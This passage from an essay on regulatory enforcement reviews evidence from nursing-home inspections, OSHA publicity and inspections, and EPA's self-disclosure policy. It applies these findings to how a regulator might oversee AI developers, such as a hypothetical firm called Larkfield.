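But the result doesn't show that a regulator could do without sanctions. Most directors already thought sanctions likely, with average estimates just under 60 percent for each one except the loss of all funding. The researchers considered these expectations unrealistically high. Because the study compared worried directors with slightly more worried ones, it can't show what either group would do if the threat disappeared. Some directors also admitted that their percentages were wild guesses, which would hide a real effect. The range of sanctions was narrow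 too. All three federal sanctions withheld money, and the model left out bad publicity, which appears to deter employers in American workplace safety.

### Having a say

Many regulators believe that firms comply more readily when they feel fairly treated, whatever the outcome. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested this with 341 nursing homes that had been inspected twice. Directors who had stayed in their jobs answered questions about whether inspectors were consistent, unbiased and respectful of their rights, whether mistakes could be corrected, and whether the directors had any influence over the process.

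A combined score for fairness had no significant effect on whether a home improved. Only one item in the score was significant on its own, which the researchers call control. Homes improved more when their directors felt that inspectors had listened to them and taken notice of what they said.

Directors who argue well might have persuaded inspectors to give them better ratings. The researchers think this unlikely because their own nurses' ratings closely matched those of the official teams. That answer is incomplete, since the nurses made their ratings on the day of the visit and much of the arguing came later.

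Directors' satisfaction with the system was much more strongly correlated with perceived fairness (0.54) than with their home's score (0.01 at the first inspection and 0.15 at the second). A regulator that judged its work by how satisfied firms were would therefore learn very little about how well they complied.

Praise had a clearer effect than fairness. Inspectors reported how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as giving credit for improvements. Among the 192 homes in the analysis, those inspected by a team that used praise one standard deviation more than average later scored about 1.5 points higher, after allowing for the home's first score and several other factors. The expected cost of sanctions again made no significant difference.

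A New Jersey inspector gave the researchers an example of control working alongside a severe sanction. Nursing homes there rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions because it ended as soon as they fixed the problem. A company in Larkfield's position might accept a block on its model's risky features for the same reason.

### Tax offenders

Few studies have tried to repeat the nursing home result with other business offenders. The main one, *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Murphy and Harris, 2007), surveyed 652 Australian tax offenders. As the theory predicts, those who had felt reintegrated rather than stigmatized during enforcement were less likely to offend again. Shame explained part of the connection. According to Harris, offenders who denied responsibility and turned their shame into anger were more likely to reoffend, while those who admitted their shame were less likely to,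 because they felt remorse.

This supports the account of shame that Ahmed and colleagues added to the theory in 2001. The survey is weaker evidence than the nursing home study in one respect, because it relied on offenders to describe how officials had treated them. People who resent paying tax may remember the same letter as more insulting than others do. The survey also dealt with individuals responsible for their own tax returns, so it can't settle whether an official's respect for one manager affects what a whole company does.

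### Paper compliance in American homes

Nursing home inspection is more legalistic in America than in Australia. Braithwaite and colleagues, who observed both, found that American homes were prone to what they call ritualism, in which people carry out the required procedure but lose sight of its purpose. American homes must write a plan of correction when inspectors cite a problem, and these plans were often rituals. American managers also tended to give in when they thought a citation was wrong, while Australian managers argued. A manager who gives in without agreeing has little reason to do more than the plan formally requires.

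One home in a large American city shows how bad this could get. A paramedic complained that two nurses had waited for an ambulance without trying to resuscitate a man in cardiac arrest, who died. Inspectors who investigated found rodent droppings, staff with no training in resuscitation, and residents who had been given their sleeping pills at eight in the morning for three weeks. Earlier enforcement had required the home to set goals in each resident's care plan, and it had set them, including one for a resident to control his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day.

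Inspectors thought one nursing home should probably close, but they took only weak action against it because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a hard time and they didn't want to go through that again. Companies have lawyers too under what Kagan calls adversarial legalism, and in this case a lawyer deterred the regulator.

The legal style does not explain every problem in these homes, and the researchers credit American regulation with real improvements, including the decline in restraints. American and English regulators also closed more bad homes and removed more incompetent managers than the Australians did, a weakness the researchers think Australia should correct. Not every American inspector acted like a prosecutor. One in Chicago told the staff of a failing home that it was close to losing its full license, then said they seemed like nice people and he would hate to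 see that happen. Day and Klein found in *The Regulation of Nursing Homes* that enforcement in the United States and Britain was strikingly similar in practice despite very different laws, which suggests that a country's reputation for toughness is a poor guide to what its inspectors do.

More recent American figures suggest that frequent penalties can still be light. *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties* (Corporate Crime Reporter, 2026) describes Schumacher's study of fines in 2023. Regulators fined 3,745 homes, about a quarter of all homes. The fines came to less than 0.25 percent of patient revenue for more than half of the fined homes, and less than 0.5 percent for about 70 percent of them. Another 225 homes paid more than 2 percent.

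At the lower figure, a home with $10 million in revenue would pay less than $25,000, which is less than it would save by leaving one nursing job empty for a year. In the enforcement game, such a fine does little to offset the gain from evasion. But Schumacher did not test whether larger fines improve care, and he notes that very large ones might damage a home's finances. Regulators can also stop payments for new residents, which may matter more to a home than the fine.

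Small fines may still damage relations between nursing homes and regulators. *Integrating Principles of Safety Culture and Just Culture Into Nursing Homes* (2021) argues that the American focus on deficiencies and sanctions often sets homes and agencies against each other and makes it harder to build a culture of safety. If that is right, penalties cause resentment in many American homes while deterring very little.

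### What became of the Australian system

Under the system that Makkai and Braithwaite studied, the government planned to inspect every home once a year, but it never provided enough money and struggled to inspect them once every two years. By 1995, some homes that officials considered low-risk had gone more than three years without a visit. After 1997 the government replaced the system with accreditation, which relies heavily on homes to assess themselves and show that they are improving. Braithwaite and colleagues describe the change as a victory for the industry.

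The new inspectors were friendly. One told the senior staff of a home, "Please blow your trumpet." Directors usually supplied the names of talkative residents for the inspectors to interview. When researchers arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney in 2005, they found staff spraying the whole building with fragrance to dull the smell of urine. Inspectors found compliance in more than 99 percent of their assessments. In about a decade, the federal government closed three homes by withdrawing their approval. Officials objected when the researchers called their staff "enforcement teams", preferring "compliance teams".

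The system was stricter when residents faced an immediate and severe risk. The accreditation agency then had to visit every day until the home had a lasting solution in place, and the government kept its sanctions until the home showed that the solution would last. Braithwaite and colleagues thought this rule helped to prevent the paper corrections they had seen in America. They also believed that professional pride was producing real improvement in many homes, and by 2007 they were cautiously hopeful about the system.

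The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry, reached the much bleaker conclusion in its 2019 interim report, *Neglect*, that regulation did not adequately deter poor care and often failed to detect it. In its 2021 final report, the commission estimated that at least one in three people in the aged care system had experienced substandard care. It also blamed inadequate funding and staffing, so inspectors were not solely at fault.

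These findings count against cooperation without disapproval, which is closer to the tolerant style than to the reintegrative one. The 1994 study had already linked tolerance with declining compliance. But what happened in Australia is also a problem for reintegrative enforcement, which needs inspectors who visit often, know the managers and are willing to tell them they have done wrong. The Australian government began cutting back on visits within a few years of the study, and the industry had good reason to welcome inspectors who praised more than they criticized.

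## Inspections, fines and press releases in American workplace safety

Friendly inspection worked poorly in Australian nursing homes. The best evidence for a more adversarial approach comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States. Its inspectors cite employers for each violation they find and usually set the fines within a few weeks. For several years, the agency also told local newspapers about the largest fines.

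### Publicity for the largest fines

In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as something close to an experiment, comparing what happened after fines on either side of it. A plant with a $41,000 fine is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the larger fine. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine just below it, and Johnson found no sign that they did. Because the two groups paid nearly the same amount, the comparison separates the effect of publicity from that of the fine.

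Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, whose managers had probably seen the news. In his 2017 draft, later inspections of these neighbors found 0.45 fewer violations on average when a fine fell just above the cutoff for a press release. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. That is a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.4 among neighbors of plants with fines below the cutoff.

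Several checks supported the result. Johnson found no effect at false cutoffs or in regions that had not used the $40,000 line before 2009. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even those close by. Serious accidents also became rarer near plants just above the cutoff, where OSHA opened 47 percent fewer inspections in response to a death or the hospitalization of three or more workers. That estimate is less certain than the one for violations, but it suggests that employers did more than tidy up for inspectors.

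### One press release or 210 inspections

Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. He explained the arithmetic in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles (50 kilometers), and these find about 30 percent fewer violations than they otherwise would. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. With these rounded figures, a release improves compliance as much as about 194 inspections (311 × 30/48), close to the published 210.

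The estimate depends heavily on how far the news travels. The 2017 draft put it at 40 or more inspections, because it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers. The comparison also slightly undervalues inspections, because it counts a release's effect on hundreds of neighbors but an inspection's effect only on the place inspected. The Department of Labor's *Organizational and geographic spillover effects* describes research in which one more inspection at a company with several sites cut serious injuries at its other sites by 2.2 percent. On the other hand, Johnson's count leaves out any improvement at workplaces that OSHA never visited. The safest conclusion is that one release did as much as dozens of inspections and perhaps a couple of hundred. Releases could not replace inspections, because OSHA could announce only what its inspectors had found.

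Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. The $40,000 cutoff removes most of this objection, since any rival explanation would need another cause that also changed at that amount. He also complained that an employer with 100 lesser violations and a $5,000 penalty got no press release, although it might have been the more dangerous place to work, and this objection is harder to answer. The Trump administration later ended the policy, according to the same article.

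### Why managers paid attention

OSHA's fines are too small and its inspections too rare to explain such a large effect. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of 8 million workplaces, and the average federal inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to about $4,600 in penalties. A selfish employer facing these odds in Scholz's enforcement game would usually break the rules and risk a fine.

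The press releases may have made OSHA look more formidable than it was. Johnson tested a version of this idea, in which managers thought the agency was cracking down on the violations in the news. If so, they should have fixed those first, but other violations fell at least as much.

He found that union strength was a better explanation. In states whose laws let workers decline to pay union dues, which tends to weaken unions, a press release had almost no effect on neighboring workplaces. In the other states, it led to 3.8 fewer violations per inspection. Employers apparently feared that workers who heard the news would demand repairs, ask for higher pay or quit. This isn't conclusive, because states with strong unions differ from the rest in other ways too. But it suggests that publicity works when someone who reads it can impose consequences on the company. At an AI developer, that might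 be a researcher who could easily take a job elsewhere.

### Whether a press release stigmatizes

Publicity need not be stigmatizing in Harris's sense, even though Michaels's phrase sounds like the opposite of reintegrative enforcement. A press release can describe a particular violation, the penalty and what the employer must do to put things right. Once the employer has done it, the agency can report that in a second release.

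OSHA's press releases criticized companies as well as their specific violations. The release about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, listed violations such as missing guardrails, but it opened by questioning the plant's safety culture and commitment to its workers. In 2015, after four workers died at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, Michaels himself described the failure of the company's safety systems in a release. He said that DuPont's chief executive came to see him as a result. In this case, harsh publicity led to the kind of meeting a reintegrative regulator would want.

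Johnson compared issuing a press release with not issuing one, rather than harsh releases with measured ones, so we can't tell from the study which part of a release had the effect. Scholz's objection to blacklists is one reason to give named companies a way to restore their reputations. The companies OSHA named did seem to improve, although Johnson calls that finding only suggestive because there were few of them. A second announcement to help restore a company's reputation might weaken the deterrent slightly, as forgiveness does in the enforcement game, but the workers whose reaction employers feared would still read the first announcement.

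### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, and injury rates usually fall after a spike with or without an inspection. This makes it hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. Between 1996 and 2006, California's state safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which avoided this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

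The injury figures come from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can increase the number of recorded injuries even as the workplace becomes safer.

Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Employment, payroll and sales were slightly higher at the inspected firms, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimate for sales was imprecise, and a drop in sales of as much as 8 percent would also fit the data.

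All the firms had a single site and at least 10 employees, so the study provides little evidence about large corporations. Reviewers at the Department of Labor rated its causal evidence as moderate, the highest rating they gave any study of OSHA enforcement.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery that covered 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that inspected workplaces had 4 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, a more modest result that fell just short of statistical significance. This figure does not adjust for the 24 percent of workplaces that lost the lottery but received an inspection within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*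 (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the reduction at 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The average inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so inspections appear to be good value even at the lower estimate.

### Inspection or punishment

Random assignment shows that inspections work, but not which part of an inspection is responsible. A visit brings an expert's advice, a list of problems, an order to fix them and often a fine. Someone who favors reintegrative enforcement could accept all of the California results and attribute them to the visit itself rather than the fine.

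Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries more than inspections without them. They estimated that a penalty inspection cut injuries that kept workers off the job by 19 percent in 1979–85, by 11 percent in 1987–91 and by a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, concluded from data for 1998–2005 that inspections had become more effective again. Johnson notes a similar pattern in pollution enforcement, where Shimshack and Ward found a large statewide drop in violations after inspections that led to a fine, and no detectable drop after those that did not.

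These comparisons are less convincing than the lotteries. Inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have the most room to improve. A visit that ends without a fine may have no effect because there was nothing to fix. To separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the visit, a regulator would have to take firms with the same violations and waive the fine for some of them at random.

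Managers also appear to respond to more than the fine. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, found that inspections also reduced injuries unrelated to the rules inspectors had cited. They think a visit makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. A penalty may help because a government bill reaches people in a company who would never read an inspector's notes, but this is a guess.

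Literature reviews disagree about the effect of fines. A 2013 Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, called it uncertain and rated the evidence low to very low quality. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. It also cites an American study that linked lower death rates to inspections and advisory visits but not to higher average penalties. Pooling studies of inspections, it estimates that inspected workplaces have a 25 percent lower risk of injury, but those studies varied enormously and the two most recent suggest a reduction of 11 percent.

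The evidence seems strongest for inspections, which reduce injuries, followed by publicity about large fines, which probably deters other firms, and weakest for fines alone. Australian nursing home directors who expected harsher sanctions did not comply better. Deterrence can also be limited to one state. Schubert and colleagues describe a study in which companies caught breaking rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states.

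### The Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA also takes a cooperative approach through its Voluntary Protection Programs, which since 1982 have recognized workplaces with exemplary safety systems and injury rates below their industry's average. Members submit annual reports and host a review every few years. OSHA exempts them from routine inspections but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, as headquarters gave regional offices targets for new members.

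OSHA's main evidence for the programs was that members reported injury rates about 50 percent below average. But a site needs a low rate to join. Levine gave Congress an example of how this comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programs' methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have lower rates by luck. Only those can join, so the members will look safer than other firms and will seem to have improved.

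The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported further problems in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Where GAO could compare the injury rates sites reported with those OSHA noted during its own reviews, the two differed for 35 percent of sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. OSHA had commissioned an outside study of the programs, but only 34 percent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. GAO concluded that the study's findings were unreliable.

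The auditors also looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five withdrew and OSHA put five on conditional status, but it let 17 stay until their next scheduled review. One of those had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept the highest rank after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

GAO did not show that the programs made anyone less safe, and some workers praised them. At one site, managers had fixed problems that workers had complained about for years. OSHA's handling of those 17 sites is also not a fair test of reintegrative enforcement, because leaving their status alone was closer to tolerance. Reintegrative enforcement would have required OSHA to confront the sites about the deaths before restoring them to good standing.

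The programs show a danger in rewarding companies for low reported injury rates. Some workers told GAO that managers used the injury-rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries. An AI regulator that gave lighter oversight to developers with few reported incidents would encourage similar pressure on their staff.

### Combining measures

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime, including crime outside workplace safety. It sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations deterred them more consistently.

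This weakens the case for punishment alone, but it doesn't favor persuasion alone either. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare the mixed approach to Braithwaite's responsive regulation. Their review is weaker evidence than the lotteries because it covers many kinds of offense and because, as they complain, researchers define corporate crime inconsistently. Braithwaite (2016) welcomed the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* but acknowledged limits in most of the tests it pooled.

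### Injuries are hard to hide

The workplace studies measure harm that people outside management can see. An inspector can spot a missing guardrail, and an injured worker has a reason to claim compensation. None of the studies counted how often managers told OSHA about a hazard that had hurt nobody and that inspectors had missed, which is the kind of report Larkfield's head of safety made. A manager who reads about a neighboring company's fine might repair the guardrails and also decide never to put doubts about safety in writing, and Johnson's data would show only the repairs.

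Some evidence suggests that harsh penalties can make companies more candid. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. According to Levine, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. He attributes the increase to better recordkeeping rather than more accidents. If he is right, fear of punishment got companies to disclose many injuries they had been leaving out, without the reduced penalties that other agencies offer to firms that report themselves.

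But workers at those plants already knew about the injuries being recorded, so falsifying the log was risky. A skipped safety test at an AI developer injures nobody at the time, and only a few employees may know about it. For a fine to work in the same way, the regulator would need another record to check against the company's account, such as a log of safety tests that the developer had to file with an outside body before each release.

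## Self-reported violations at the US Environmental Protection Agency

OSHA used heavy fines to get fuller injury records, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, uses leniency to encourage reporting. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbor. It combines elements of reintegrative and adversarial enforcement, because it rewards firms that report themselves and keeps the full penalty for those that don't.

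### What a firm has to do

EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back whatever the firm gained by breaking the law. A firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for gravity, though EPA may still collect the gain. Suppose a factory saved $300,000 by running without a required filter, and EPA would normally add $1 million for gravity. If the factory qualifies, it owes at most $300,000.

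To get the full discount, the firm must have found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. A firm that finds a violation some other way but meets the other conditions gets 75 percent off the gravity part, so the factory would owe $250,000 plus its savings. The policy therefore rewards firms for looking for violations as well as reporting them. EPA also promises not to ask routinely for audit reports, which should ease firms' fear that an audit will only create evidence for investigators.

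The firm must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and, in most cases, correct it within 60 days of discovery. It must also take steps to prevent a recurrence, cooperate with the agency, and come forward before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation anyway. If the violation was a crime, EPA won't recommend prosecuting a firm that meets the conditions.

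EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or settlement. It also excludes a firm that had a closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or a pattern of them across its facilities in the past five years.

The 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. At Larkfield, that would be the day the engineer noticed the missing test, even if the head of safety heard about it a month later. The policy excludes violations that a firm finds through legally required monitoring. If the law had required Larkfield's quarterly summary, the company might have lost its discount. An AI regulator that copied this condition would narrow its safe harbor every time it required more monitoring.

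### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proved that leniency toward firms that confess need not weaken deterrence.

Suppose the regulator has a probability p of catching a violation the firm hasn't reported, and fines the firm s if it does. A firm that reports its own violation pays a smaller fine, r. A firm that stays silent pays ps on average, so a firm that cares only about money will report if r is no more than ps. When deciding whether to break the rule in the first place, it compares what it would gain with the smaller of r and ps. If the regulator sets r at or just below ps, the expected fine is almost the same as it was without the discount, so the firm is about as reluctant to break the rule as before, but it now reports the violations it commits.

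For example, suppose the regulator has a 10 percent chance of catching a violation and the fine is $50 million. A firm that stays silent pays $5 million on average, so a firm that reports itself should pay slightly less, say $4.9 million. A firm that would gain $4 million from the violation obeys the rule with or without this discount. A firm that would gain $8 million breaks the rule either way, but with the discount it reports the violation and the regulator is certain to collect $4.9 million.

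Self-reporting also saves the regulator work. Without it, the regulator might have to examine 10 of 100 firms to keep the chance of detection at 10 percent. If 30 firms report themselves, it can keep the same chance of detection for the other 70 by examining 7.

When violations are hard to detect, the discount has to be very large, 90 percent in this example. EPA's 75 percent discount would leave a fine of $12.5 million, well above the expected fine of $5 million for staying silent. A selfish firm would accept it only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 25 percent. Kaplow and Shavell thought that many real discounts were too small for this reason.

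A complete waiver has the opposite problem, because a firm could break the rule on purpose and then confess without paying anything. EPA limits this by excluding repeat violations and keeping its right to take back the firm's gain. But taking back the gain can also discourage reports. A firm that saved $8 million by breaking the rule would pay $8 million if it reported. If it stayed silent, it would face a 10 percent chance of paying $58 million, or $5.8 million on average, so silence would be cheaper. EPA can choose not to collect the gain, but a firm can't count on that when deciding whether to report.

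A safe harbor can at most preserve the deterrence that fines and detection already provide. If outsiders have a 1 percent chance of learning about a skipped safety test, a $50 million fine costs a developer only $500,000 on average. If the regulator charged developers more than that for reporting themselves, they would save money by staying silent. To charge more, it would have to raise the fine or get better at detecting skipped tests.

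### Other liability

Kaplow and Shavell's model has one authority and one fine, but a real report may also reach customers, investors and other agencies. Suppose a report has a 20 percent chance of triggering $100 million in other liability. Reporting then costs the firm $20 million more on average. Staying silent costs $2 million more on average, because the firm has a 10 percent chance of being caught by the regulator and facing the same lawsuits.

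| Average cost to the firm | If it reports | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No discount and no other liability | $50 million | $5 million |
| Fine cut to $4.9 million, no other liability | $4.9 million | $5 million |
| Fine cut to $4.9 million, other liability in full | $24.9 million | $7 million |
| Fine waived, other liability in full | $20 million | $7 million |
| Fine cut to $4.9 million, 90 percent of a reporter's other liability removed | $6.9 million | $7 million |

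The firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine, because it still faces $20 million in expected liability. It will report only if the safe harbor also removes at least $13 million of that liability. If the regulator wants to keep its $4.9 million, the safe harbor has to remove about 90 percent of the liability. In general, a firm will report only if the total cost of reporting is no more than the full cost of being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

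EPA can't promise most of this on its own. The Audit Policy covers only the penalties EPA seeks and its advice to prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a neighbor with a polluted well from suing. Some states have gone further by making audit findings privileged, which keeps them out of court, or by granting immunity from penalties. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, by Guerrero and Innes, compared states and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity tended to increase it. Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict roughly this result, since sweeping immunity makes the penalty for a confessed violation too low.

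A compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case from other records. Injured people could still get compensation, but a firm would worry that the report would show plaintiffs where to look. For AI developers, the restriction would also have to bind other agencies that can demand developers' records, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

This kind of protection is hard to combine with reintegrative enforcement, under which Larkfield agreed to publish an account of its lapse. If publishing the account exposes the company to $20 million in expected liability, its lawyers will fight to keep the account private or to leave out anything useful.

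The safe harbor must also work for the person who decides whether to report. EPA's promise about prosecution applies to the entity that discloses, so it may do little to reassure a manager who ordered the violation and can block the disclosure. American aviation rules, by contrast, protect individual pilots who report their own mistakes.

### What brings firms forward

If firms weigh reporting against the chance of being caught, more of them should report violations when regulators are watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this on the Audit Policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them for closer scrutiny. Immunity from prosecution for reported violations also made reports more likely. Hazardous waste facilities that inspectors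 visit frequently also disclose more.

Fear of detection may not fully explain the increase in reporting. Regulators pay more attention to troubled facilities, which have more to report, and an inspection can alert managers to problems they hadn't noticed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms stop disclosing problems when a regulator becomes stricter. Facilities under pressure reported more under the Audit Policy, probably because they had reason to fear detection and could report violations in exchange for reduced penalties. The study doesn't show what happens across an industry after one harsh and well-publicized case.

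In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied which facilities kept their promise to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

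Adversarial regulators usually combine close monitoring with explicit threats, but here only the monitoring was associated with real improvement. The surveys of Australian nursing home directors had similar results. A threat may get a firm to send a letter without persuading its staff to keep up the audits afterward.

### Whether firms that reported polluted less

Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a draft of a study published three years later. Toffel and Short examined whether these facilities went on to have fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured or overfilled tanks. Regular audits might prevent some of these releases. For example, a New Jersey official told the researchers that storage tanks need a surrounding wall large enough to hold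 the contents if the tank bursts, and that maintaining the wall keeps a leak from spreading.

The draft drew on more than 560,000 yearly records from facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, accidental releases became less frequent at facilities that had reported their own violations. But the improvement was significant only at those with clean records, and the draft found no evidence of it at those with a history of violations. Short (2008), summarizing the draft, wrote that disclosure can distinguish "great" facilities from "good" ones but can't show whether a bad one has become good.

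In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Most voluntary programs have weaker results. The 2008 draft cites a review by Darnall and Sides, which found that participants in voluntary environmental programs improved no more than other firms did. Toffel and Short think the difference lies in the burden of taking part. A careless firm could join EPA's WasteWise program as easily as a careful one, by filling in a short online form. Admitting a violation is riskier, so firms with a lot to hide may stay away.

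The same reasoning limits what the study can prove about the policy. If disclosure attracts firms that are already serious about compliance, they might have improved without any discount. That is a serious problem for a regulator deciding whether leniency makes firms safer, but a minor one for deciding where to send inspectors, which only requires knowing which firms are likely to comply.

The pollution figures also came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which EPA compiles from companies' own reports, so they are not an independent count of failures. This may bias the results against the study's conclusion, because a facility that starts auditing itself will probably notice and record more of its spills, which would make its performance look worse. Other evidence is less encouraging, since audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste generators in Michigan.

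### Trivial violations

Critics of the Audit Policy say that firms use it to report minor violations. EPA partly agreed in 2008. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working*, the agency said that many reported violations had been minor paperwork problems, and it hoped to hear more about violations that were harming health or the environment. A few disclosures involved serious offenses and ended in multimillion-dollar fines.

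A paperwork violation can still matter. Toffel and Short's examples include failing to report toxic emissions and failing to label hazardous materials, which can leave neighbors and firefighters unaware of a danger. Larkfield's missing test would also look like a paperwork violation, since nothing had leaked and nobody was hurt. An AI regulator might learn more from reports of such violations than from waiting for an accident.

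EPA's numbers are consistent with the adversarial side's prediction that voluntary schemes miss the most serious facts. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused the discount because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to an EPA document quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. One refusal involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death.

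But the policy discourages such reports, because a firm whose violation has seriously hurt someone knows it won't get the discount. We therefore can't infer from EPA's experience whether firms would report grave violations if they were rewarded for it. Denying the discount for actual harm is easier to defend than denying it for danger, because harm often comes to light anyway, while only the firm may know about a danger.

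In 2015, EPA also opened an online portal, eDisclosure, that processes routine disclosures automatically. This saves time on late forms and missing labels, but serious problems can go unnoticed. In June 2022, the agency's Inspector General found that EPA lacked adequate controls for spotting possible crimes or imminent hazards among the disclosures, according to the National Law Review.

A manager who files a routine disclosure through the portal may never meet an official, so the policy has little to do with reintegrative shaming. The studies of the Audit Policy therefore test the effects of penalty discounts and inspections, and they provide almost no evidence about the value of treating violators with respect.

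### Whether regulators look away

A firm might also report a small violation to persuade inspectors to leave it alone. EPA officially held that audits don't replace inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others.

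Regulators did inspect these firms less. Toffel and Short conclude in their published study that the relief was warranted because the firms had improved. In the draft, they add that regulators cut back significantly only at facilities with clean records and kept watching the rest. But in hazardous waste data from the policy's early years, facilities with poor records got a larger reduction in their chance of inspection than those with good records, so a bad firm might have gained by disclosing strategically.

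In a version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, the regulator can safely stop examining firms that confess to the worst kind, because those firms have nothing worse to hide. It should most often examine firms that report nothing, and examine firms that confess to something minor nearly as often.

Suppose firms that report pay $5 million for a major violation and $1 million for a minor one, and the maximum fine is $50 million. A firm that confesses to a minor violation to hide a major one pays $1 million and risks another $49 million. For this to cost the firm $5 million on average, the same as reporting the major violation, the regulator must have about an 8 percent chance of catching it (4/49). If the firm reports nothing, the chance must be 10 percent (5/50). A small confession should therefore earn a firm only a small reduction in scrutiny. Even this may be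 too generous to a company with many operations, because the model assumes each firm commits at most one violation, while a real company that confesses to a serious violation may be hiding another.

### The policy in 2026

In June 2026, EPA's website still listed the nine conditions and the same discounts. It also listed special terms for new owners who want a "clean start" at a recently acquired facility. New owners are promising candidates for a safe harbor because they can report violations that began under someone else's management.

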